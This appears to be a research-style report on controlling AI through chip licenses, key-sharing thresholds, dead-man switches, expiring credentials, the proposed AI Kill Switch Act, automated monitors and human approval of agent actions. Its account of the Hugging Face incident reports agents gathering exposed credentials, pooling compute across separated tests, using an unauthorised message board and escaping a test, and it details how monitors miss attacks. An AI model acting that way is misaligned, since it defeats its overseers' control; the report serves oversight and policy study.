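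| Retrofit | A new or replacement part in existing servers | 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Custom hardware | The design of the AI chip or its circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Needs the manufacturer's help and cannot protect chips already sold |

The longest estimate is one to four years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier work. If every manufacturer had started on the day the report came out, the changeover would have ended between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Custom hardware therefore could not have met the report's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction.

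For that reason Petrie and Aarne recommend beginning with the network card, the component that connects a server to the rest of its cluster. It already handles the data passing between servers, and a company other than the chip's manufacturer can replace it. Amazon, for example, fits its own network cards to servers with Nvidia chips. Any option would also have to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if the project had strong high-level support.

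### Automatic rules and licenses at someone's discretion

Under an automatic rule, every chip applies the same test to every owner. Guarantee processors might refuse to continue any training run above a certain size until the model had passed a safety evaluation. No official decides individual cases, so none can favour a friend or punish an enemy. A discretionary license, by contrast, lets an authority decide about one developer, chip or training run using information the chip lacks, such as the result of an audit.

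Key holders' discretion is helpful when the facts are in dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of a state that reports some of its chips as lost. Other states may suspect that the chips are in a secret data centre. If the missing chips need licenses to run, and everyone can confirm that nobody has issued any, their location no longer matters much. An automatic rule could not treat those chips differently from the rest.

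A chip's owner can also accept a rule voluntarily, in what the reports call a binding commitment. The owner cannot cancel the rule before a fixed period ends, and the chip can prove this to others. Two rival developers could each accept a limit on condition that the other did too, without a regulator. Each would promise to renew well before the old commitment expired, so a failure to renew would give the other advance warning.

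Automatic rules best address the complaint about concentrated power, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that chips could not rely on them alone, at least at first. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to test for it while the developer tries to fool the test. Early enclosures will also need physical inspections, which require a register of who has which chips and where. Such a register removes the privacy Dalrymple had hoped for.

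The reports also propose that each version of the automatic rules expire after a set time, for example three months, because an owner who disliked a new rule could otherwise decline to install it. A chip that had not received the next version would lock or fall back to a more restricted mode. Signing an update would therefore be much like renewing an operating license for every chip at once. The signers could not single out one owner as easily as a licensing authority could, but if they failed to agree on an update, all the chips would lock or fall back together.

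Aarne and Petrie also question whether states should want enforcement at all. If chips only verify compliance, a state that catches a rival cheating can respond immediately, because nothing restrains its own chips. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its own could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. They conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if verification was enough to address the danger. This is a large concession, since they designed a way to enforce rules, and it favours using the guarantee processor mainly to verify compliance.

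### Dividing the keys

Whichever kind of control states choose, somebody has to sign the licenses or the updates. In Petrie and Aarne's method for sharing that power, the guarantee processor stores a list of *n* public keys, one for each key holder. When an update arrives, the processor counts the valid signatures from different key holders and accepts the update if there are at least *k*. Key holders don't have to share secrets with each other, and more important changes can require more signatures.

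Suppose five regulators each hold a key, and chips need licenses signed by any three of them. Someone who wants to issue illegitimate licenses must obtain three keys by stealing them or corrupting their holders. Licensing also stops if three regulators refuse to sign or cannot be reached, since only two remain. In general, if *k* of *n* key holders must sign, misuse takes *k* keys and a deadlock takes *n* − *k* + 1 missing signatures, so raising the threshold makes misuse harder but deadlock easier.

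The balance shifts quickly, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands during a year, each regulator has a 10% chance of failing to sign at any given renewal, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance in a year that enough keys are compromised | Chance that a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
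| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures keeps both risks below 1%, but the risk of a failed renewal recurs each time a license expires. With weekly licenses, the chance of at least one failed renewal in a year is about 36%, compared with about 3% if the licenses last three months. A regime that uses short license periods to stop chips quickly may therefore have to require fewer signatures or allow owners a small reserve of licenses.

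Real key holders would not be independent, either. Five allied governments might all refuse a license for the same political reason, or store their keys in the same flawed product. Adding another ally would then give less protection than calculated.

One flexHEG option sets the lowest possible threshold for licenses. A license from any one of several major governments is enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to refuse to disable it. This protects owners well against a hostile regulator, because a company in a dispute with the US government could ask the EU or China for a license instead. But it also lets the most permissive government decide. If four of five governments wanted to halt a dangerous training run, the fifth could keep it going by licensing the chips.

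Requiring more signatures has the opposite effect when the key holders are signing new rules, because a rule usually restricts owners, while a license frees them. Owners who fear abuse should therefore want few signatures on a license and many on a rule. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme requires every approver to sign a change in the rules. They expect major states to insist on this, since a majority could otherwise pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. However, this requirement also lets the approver least worried about a risk block any rule against it.

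Unanimity also creates a risk of blackmail. If the current rules are about to expire, one approver could refuse to sign the next version unless the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group extend the existing rules in the meantime, but the size of that group also creates problems. If one signature were enough, a state could approve a stricter rule in public and quietly extend the old one for its own data centres. If an extension took two of three approvers, any two could threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest partial remedies, including having chips attest to the version of the rules they are running, but none removes the conflict.

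### What exists in late 2026

Attestation is already a commercial product. OPAQUE reports that it ran its full key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers from two cloud companies. The public demonstration runs only in ordinary software on made-up evidence, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic, not the cryptography of any AI chip.

It is less certain that this technology can be used at the scale of a frontier training run. In early 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover jobs that spanned several servers. Ansari reported in April 2026 that it was still limited to one AI chip at a time, but took this from an older source, so newer products may support more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, concludes that governance built fully into chips is not yet available for most hardware, although existing hardware can protect model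 weights.

Tamper protection has advanced in related chips. In November 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced a line of chips with a layer of sensors bonded across the back (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). If someone removes or tampers with the layer, the chip will not start. AMD is selling the chips for defence, infrastructure, finance and data-centre networking. They are not the large processors that train frontier models, but networking is the part of the data centre where Petrie and Aarne would start.

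FlexHEG has received modest funding. In July 2024 the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) then invited proposals that could produce prototypes within 12 months. The fund coordinates grants from several donors, and its *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants. The largest sums were for Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). Most of the rest was for TamperSec and several university groups. One working prototype, which predates the 2025 reports, monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail.

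Later plans allow more time and money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a version compatible with leading AI chips. IFP's essay proposes a public programme of about $30 million over three years. Industry would then still have to turn the prototype into a product. Another call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, prioritises firmware updates and retrofits that could be ready within one to five years over designs that need entirely new chips.

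No group of rival governments has agreed on who would hold the keys or how many of their signatures to require. Petrie and colleagues expect that governments would also have to monitor the chip factories, keep a register of powerful AI chips, and take samples apart to check that they match the published design before they could trust such chips.

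## The case for dead-man switches and expiring permissions in running AI systems

Chips that could resist tampering by a determined owner are years away, but the companies that run AI systems already control the servers, accounts and passwords those systems use. Some advocates therefore want an AI agent to lose access to something it needs unless a person keeps renewing that access. Operators can set this up with existing software, but they can undo it just as easily, so it works only if the company wants to keep control of its own agents.

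### What lapses, and who renews it

Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Arrangement | What lapses | After how long | Who renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular confirmation | Permission to keep running | A fixed interval, from minutes to days | The operator on duty |
| Short-lived credential | Access to one service, such as a database | Often about an hour | A server, acting on somebody's authority |
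| Spending or compute quota | Permission to buy or compute more | Whenever the agent has used it up | Whoever controls the budget |
| Approval of consequential actions | Permission for a single action | As soon as the agent has acted | The user or a designated approver |

A dead-man switch requires people to confirm regularly that the agents should keep running. If nobody resets its timer, it suspends the agents or cuts the power to their machines. The timer must be out of the agents' reach. For a whole cluster, it could be as simple as a mechanical switch on the electricity supply.

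A credential is the key that lets an agent use a service. If the key never expires, an agent that misbehaves, or anyone who steals the key, keeps access until somebody notices and revokes it. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, for example, an agent found 14 working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Temporary credentials limit this damage. Those from Amazon's cloud service last an hour by default.

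However, software usually renews temporary credentials automatically, so they make AI systems no more dependent on people than automatically renewed chip licenses do. As with those licenses, the remedy is to have a person regularly extend the renewing server's authority, though perhaps at the end of each shift instead of every few days. Credentials do allow precise control. According to Axios, MuleSoft's commercial kill switch can block them to halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account.

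The more an agent does, the sooner its quota runs out. An agent with $200 to spend stops after 20 hours if it spends $10 an hour, and after two hours if it spends $100 an hour. Quotas are useful against a runaway agent, but they hardly restrain one that does something harmful that uses little of the quota, such as deleting a database. Like budgets for single chips, quotas for individual agents fail to limit a group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that pooled computing power across tests the company had meant to keep separate.

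Under the last arrangement, the agent does routine work freely but must wait for a person's approval before it takes a consequential action, such as making a payment or publishing a document. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, recommends human approval for such actions even though the company's monitoring can stop a conversation automatically. An approval requirement is a kind of dead-man switch, because the agent cannot proceed if nobody answers.

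### Stopping without an alarm

The main argument for dead-man switches and expiring licenses is that they work even if nobody has recognised the danger. People often see a warning but fail to understand it, or do not tell the person who could act. By OpenAI's account, an internal team observed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing. A dead-man switch also works in an emergency when the people who would give a stop command cannot, for instance because they have lost access to their accounts.

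This argument applies only if the danger also interrupts the confirmations. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the affected service in July and restarted the tests, so they would presumably also have renewed a permission to keep running. A dead-man switch protects against losing contact with a system, but it gives much less protection if the system misbehaves while its operators are present and believe all is well.

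The main drawback of a dead-man switch is that it also stops the system when people are merely absent. Suppose an operator misses one confirmation in every 1,000 for an innocent reason, such as illness or a dead phone. With hourly confirmations, or 8,760 a year, the system would stop needlessly about nine times a year. With daily confirmations, it would do so about once every three years, but a system that had escaped its operators' control could run for up to 24 hours before the switch fired, and for 12 hours on average.

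If either of two people could confirm, and their absences were independent, needless stops would fall to less than one a century, even with hourly checks. But either person could then keep the system running after the other had decided to let it stop, which is the same trade-off that arises in dividing license keys.

Needless stops do more harm as other services come to rely on the agents, much as a website can go down when someone forgets to renew its security certificate. Operators can reduce the harm by letting an agent that has missed a confirmation read files but not change them or spend money, or by having it hand its work to a simpler backup system. They need to test such a fallback in advance, since it will start when the people who understand it are away.

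### Stop commands in Congress

The US Congress is considering a stop command instead. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

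The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order a response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills ten or more people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor.

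A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force during the review. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The Secretary's emergency power therefore begins only after something has gone wrong. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so officials with no other source of information might hear of it two weeks after the company did. They would then have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The bill contains no dead-man rule, under which a system would stop during this time unless somebody actively kept it running.

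The bill's sponsors respond that companies currently have no legal duty to be able to stop their systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares the requirement to the brakes on a car and argues that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work.

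Critics say the switch itself would be dangerous. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls it a deliberately engineered vulnerability that attackers would try to exploit, and warns that banks, power grids and water systems will come to depend on the agents it could disable. The article also expects foreign governments to avoid American agents that Washington can turn off. This second objection is stronger. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already shut it down, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in June 2026, so for those models the bill would mainly add a legal power that would worry foreign customers, rather than a new technical weakness.

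The article's complaint about testing is also serious. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach began in a test. The exclusion might not apply after the agents had broken out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally, and the bill covers companies for systems they make available to others. A law written in response to the breach might therefore not have covered it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the government would still depend on private companies to carry out its orders.

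The bill has made little progress. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten of them Democrats, and no recorded votes. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus from January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

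### OpenAI's plan to stop without waiting for people

OpenAI is trying to make the stop command faster. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a system in which simple detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

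Dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company requires this monitoring whenever models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For its more capable Astra models, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

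The 30-minute rule resembles a dead-man switch in that staff who remain unsure should stop the activity, but someone still has to answer the alert and carry out the pause. OpenAI could turn it into a dead-man switch by having the activity pause automatically after 30 minutes unless a person has cleared it.

On 26 August, OpenAI stated that its end goal was to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would take people out of the decision. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI repeated this goal on 2 September in its reply to 31 members of Congress. He also notes that OpenAI has not published the total time between an alert and a stopped agent.

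Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while people decide, but it would still need a detector to recognise the danger, and detectors can fail badly at this. Anthropic reported testing one monitoring system against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the system missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight of them every time. A dead-man switch needs no detector, but it relies on the human signal meaning what its designers assume.

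### A pedal that stayed down

Trains have long had dead-man controls, but an Australian accident shows that these can fail to detect an incapacitated driver. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left the track near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing the driver and six passengers. A Special Commission of Inquiry under Peter McInerney concluded that the driver had probably had a heart attack. The train had a foot pedal that was supposed to apply the brakes if the driver stopped holding it in position, but the weight of his legs appears to have kept it there. The train entered a curve at about 117 kilometres an hour, almost twice the limit of 60. The guard had access to an emergency brake but did not use it.

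The pedal could detect only pressure. The designers treated pressure as a sign of alertness because an alert driver normally supplies it, but in the emergency for which they had fitted the pedal, it stayed pressed although the driver was not alert. A confirmation button for an AI system could fail the same way, because a person can press it out of habit, or a script can press it for them.

### How people answer AI agents

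Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, traditionally asked its user's permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they approve without paying attention, because most of the requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

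Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests.

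The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither point easily explains why the testers' performance fell so far within a session. The experiment is good evidence that frequent requests reduce attention, but weaker evidence of how often developers would approve a dangerous command in their own systems.

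Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, so the mode may not have caused the difference.

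Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

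People seem more likely to approve an agent's actions automatically as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may just be tired of clicking, and the two explanations have different implications for safety. Even users who have learned to trust the agent from hundreds of harmless actions know little about the risk of a rare, disastrous one.

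Even a careless approver provides one safeguard, because an agent that must ask permission will wait if the person leaves. Users lose that safeguard when they turn the requests off. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, and the company announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking for approval after the automated check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the process ends instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent therefore still depends on people to some extent, but only after the automated check has repeatedly found something wrong.

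### Making the human signal mean more

One reply is to ask people less often and about more important decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, so they evidently read the plans. But a rejection may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently, so the figure does not show that people would spot a dangerous plan.

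Some users already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each step when the agent reviews other people's code for him. An organisation could make the same distinction in its rules, automatically approving changes it can easily reverse and requiring a human decision for those that affect other people.

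Asking people for approval less often would not be enough by itself. Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. The requests would also have to make the consequences clear to someone who has not followed every step, for example by stating that a command will permanently delete customer records. If an automated check chooses which requests people see, they never judge the dangerous commands it wrongly lets through, which made up 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment.

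A vigilance device checks a train driver's attention directly by requiring a response to a signal at intervals, and it applies the brakes if no response comes. The Waterfall inquiry recommended at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacity, and the railway later added vigilance devices to its trains. A driver who has collapsed cannot respond to the signal, but a distracted driver may respond automatically.

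For AI agents, a better check would be a request with a known right answer. Anthropic's experiment could serve as a model. An operator would occasionally insert a fake dangerous request and withdraw the authority to approve real ones from anyone who accepts it. A few tests would be enough to identify someone who is barely reading. An attentive approver who catches 90% of dangerous requests would miss three in a row 0.1% of the time, while one who catches 5% would do so 86% of the time. However, the tests would add to the interruptions that tired people out, and approvers might learn to recognise the fakes.

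Even with a second approver, most dangerous commands would still get through if both approvers are inattentive. Two people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, assuming that they judge independently and that either can block the action. If both have already answered 50 requests, the figure falls to just under 10%. Their judgements may not be independent, since each may relax because they believe the other is checking. The train at Waterfall crashed even though a second person had a brake.

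Pairing a person with an automated check is more effective, but nearly all of the benefit in Anthropic's experiment came from the automated check. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. If either the check or the testers could have blocked a command, the total would have risen to only 943.

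## The case against remote control of chips

A lock that stops a chip when a permission expires gives someone power over someone else's computer. Opponents think this power would create worse dangers than those it is meant to prevent. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips and would have to build the locks into them, published the best-known statement of this case, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025).

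The security argument against remote control rests on defence in depth, the engineering principle of protecting a system with several layers so that no single weakness can bring it down. A built-in switch deliberately breaks this principle, because anyone who gains control of it could stop every chip that has one. Nvidia calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Petrie's embedded off-switches are open to the same criticism. Each chip would contain thousands of separate locks, but they would all depend on the same key holder.

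Nvidia also argues that customers will distrust a product that someone else can switch off. It compares this to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia rejects the comparison to features that find or erase a phone remotely, because those are optional and the phone's owner controls them. The difference is real, but an optional feature would make a poor export control because a smuggler would leave it off.

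Nvidia has a financial interest in opposing remote control, since it would lose sales if customers distrusted its chips or if governments enforced export controls more strictly. But it can cite a case in which the US government tried something similar and failed.

### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it to encrypt telephone calls strongly while still letting investigators listen when they had legal authority. The method, known as key escrow, had four steps:

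1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave them to two federal agencies, so that neither could use it alone.
2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key.
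4. Investigators who intercepted the call could read the serial number, get both parts of the permanent key from the agencies, recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in this system. The receiving chip was supposed to reject a call if the block of data was not genuine, but its check was too weak. A user could therefore send a block that was useless to investigators and still use Clipper's encryption.

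Civil-liberties groups, technology companies and many cryptographers opposed Clipper from the start. Few people bought phones that contained it, and customers who wanted encryption could get it from products the government had no key to. By 1996 the government had given up on the chip.

Nvidia writes that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with Clipper's software. The most famous flaw, found by Blaze, let users escape the government's control but did not expose anyone's calls to criminals. It is therefore a better argument that built-in controls may not work than that they endanger their users. Clipper's commercial failure supports Nvidia more directly, because customers stayed away without waiting for anyone to steal or abuse the keys.

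Someone who misused Clipper's keys could listen to private conversations, which could never be made secret again. Misusing an operating license system could instead stop computers from working, which is usually reversible but can do much more damage in the meantime.

### What a hacker could do

Proponents respond to the fear of hackers by arguing that a license needs no remote access. The owner can carry it to the chip on a memory stick, and the chip accepts no stop command that an intruder could forge. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licenses, which would defeat the purpose of the lock, but this wouldn't switch off anyone's computer because licenses only keep chips running.

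For licenses of this kind, the reply refutes the worst version of Nvidia's objection, in which a hacker disables the world's AI chips with one message. It does not apply to designs in which chips obey a stop command. It applies only partly to flexHEG, because flexHEG's key holders could also sign new rules for chips already in use. A thief who stole enough of their keys could sign a rule that disabled those chips, so flexHEG guards against this by dividing the keys among several holders.

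Attackers could still stop licensed chips by blocking renewals, for instance by disabling the key holder's servers. Backup servers and spare licenses would reduce this risk by giving the key holder time to recover, but they would not eliminate it. Nvidia's principle of defence in depth therefore still counts against licensing, though less heavily than against a kill switch.

Today's chips already have central weaknesses. An H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a thief with Nvidia's signing key could do serious harm. A licensing system would add another set of keys to protect and more organisations that could mishandle them.

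### What a government could do

Many opponents worry more about misuse by the rightful key holder than about stolen keys. A government could refuse licenses to a foreign company during a trade dispute, or to a domestic company that had displeased it. The company's data centres would fall idle as their licenses expired, without any official having to visit them.

Governments already use their power over AI suppliers. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was meant to exclude foreigners, but it cut off everyone. Satellite links raise a related problem. Newsroom America's news roundup *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a dispute over Ukraine's access to SpaceX's Starshield network. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says restrictions on the network are hampering the country's defences against drones,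 while SpaceX denies slowing it down. Whoever is right, Ukraine depends on a service it does not control and has no quick remedy beyond complaining to others.

Licenses that need no remote access do little to prevent abuse, because the chip's owner still depends on the key holder for the next license. Publishing the design does not help much either, because a key holder who refuses a license for a bad reason is using the mechanism as designed.

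Dividing the keys can help, depending on who holds them. Clipper's keys were divided, but both parts went to agencies of the same government, which reassured few critics. The flexHEG option that lets any one of several rival governments renew a license would stop a single government from blocking renewal, but the most permissive government would then decide which licenses were renewed. If several American agencies or a group of close allies held the keys, a customer in India or Brazil would have little more protection than with a single key holder.

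This objection applies most strongly to proposals for enforcing American export controls. These proposals need a key holder that will refuse licenses when the US government wants it to, and foreign customers object to that.

### What a mistake could do

Nvidia's processors are also used outside AI data centres. The company's statement gives CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars as examples. If all of those processors needed licenses, a clerical error could interrupt medical scans or disable a radar.

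Proponents reply that they would put locks only in data-centre AI chips. That answers the objection for a scanner that runs on an ordinary built-in processor, as long as legislators keep to that limit. But legislators may be tempted to go further. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would require location checks even on some high-end consumer graphics processors.

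The limit gives less protection to services that run in data centres. A hospital may own no AI chips but still rely on rented ones to run a program that reads scans. An ordinary technical failure can interrupt such services widely. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot around the world, and traders had to do business by phone and fax, Newsroom America reported. Microsoft said the cause was not a cybersecurity incident.

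A failure that affects every license renewal at once is more dangerous than a mistake about one owner, which would be easy to contain. Suppose a million chips use seven-day licenses, the expiry dates are spread evenly over the week, and no owner has a spare license. If the licensing server fails for one day, about 143,000 chips stop working, and if it fails for a week, all of them stop.

Owners could avoid most of this by getting each new license when the old one was half used. The server could then be down for three and a half days before any chip stopped. But a deliberate refusal to renew licenses would also take longer to work, with the first chips stopping after three and a half days and the last after ten and a half, instead of all stopping within a week. The extra time that protects a hospital from a broken server would also let a dangerous training run continue for longer.

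Key holders could try to avoid this trade-off by giving essential services longer licenses. However, cloud companies run many customers' work on the same machines, so a longer license for the chips a hospital uses would also cover other customers' work. Issuing long licenses, keeping backup servers and controlling only data-centre chips would all make a harmful mistake less likely, but they would not rule one out.

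### Nvidia's summons in China

Foreign suspicion was a problem for Nvidia before any government had required a lock. In late July 2025 Chinese officials summoned its representatives over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the United States had recently approved for sale to China. They discussed American efforts to track chips and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia strongly denied the H20 had tracking functions. Days later the company published its statement against back doors. It needed to convince Chinese customers that its chips had no hidden controls while persuading American legislators not to require them.

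The summons supports Nvidia's argument about trust, since a proposal in Washington was enough to cast doubt on chips already on sale. But it is weak evidence of how other customers would react, because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and so had another reason to discredit Nvidia's.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this distrust could defeat the controls. If foreign governments regard tracked chips as suspect, their companies may buy from other countries, and American safeguards would then apply to hardware that fewer people use. Tom's Hardware adds that other regions might demand matching controls. A manufacturer could then face several governments that each wanted access to the same chip.

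Proponents can best answer concerns about trust by making the design open. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption algorithm secret, whereas flexHEG's designers would publish the design of the guarantee processor. Buyers with the necessary laboratories could then check for hidden functions. Openness would answer the charge of a secret back door, but customers could still object to the control itself.

### Location checks in place of locks

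While this argument continued, Congress turned to a weaker measure. In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters about plans for a bill. It would require regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for keeping chips from starting up unless their owners had the proper export license.

On 15 May, a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored. The bill would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It included the tracking part of Foster's plan but did not require a mechanism to keep chips from starting.

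A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing the chip's signed reply to a challenge. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel in both directions. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network.

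A check of this kind reports on a chip but does not stop it. A chip that replies from the wrong country, or never replies, keeps working, and someone has to notice and respond in another way, such as by refusing to sell the buyer more chips. Supporters can therefore answer that the bill does not create a kill switch.

The location reports are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. The method also cannot identify who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting computing in Malaysia.

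### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would require a mechanism for detecting whether smugglers had diverted exported chips, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America lists the options as inspections of data centres, declarations by companies, and location signals from the chips. The department could therefore carry out the law without changing the hardware, at least at first.

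Companies would also have to tell the department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines with those in the original bill.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if the bill became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
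| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the department judged them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

Rehman, who has no legal background, blames industry pressure for the longer deadlines. The timing fits that explanation. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, replaces 180 days with one year in the main requirement, and trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the same month. But the drafters may also have thought a year was more realistic. Rehman's complaint about inspections is easier to judge, because the bill calls only for "periodic" ones, and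 an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide smuggled chips.

### How the industry's position changed

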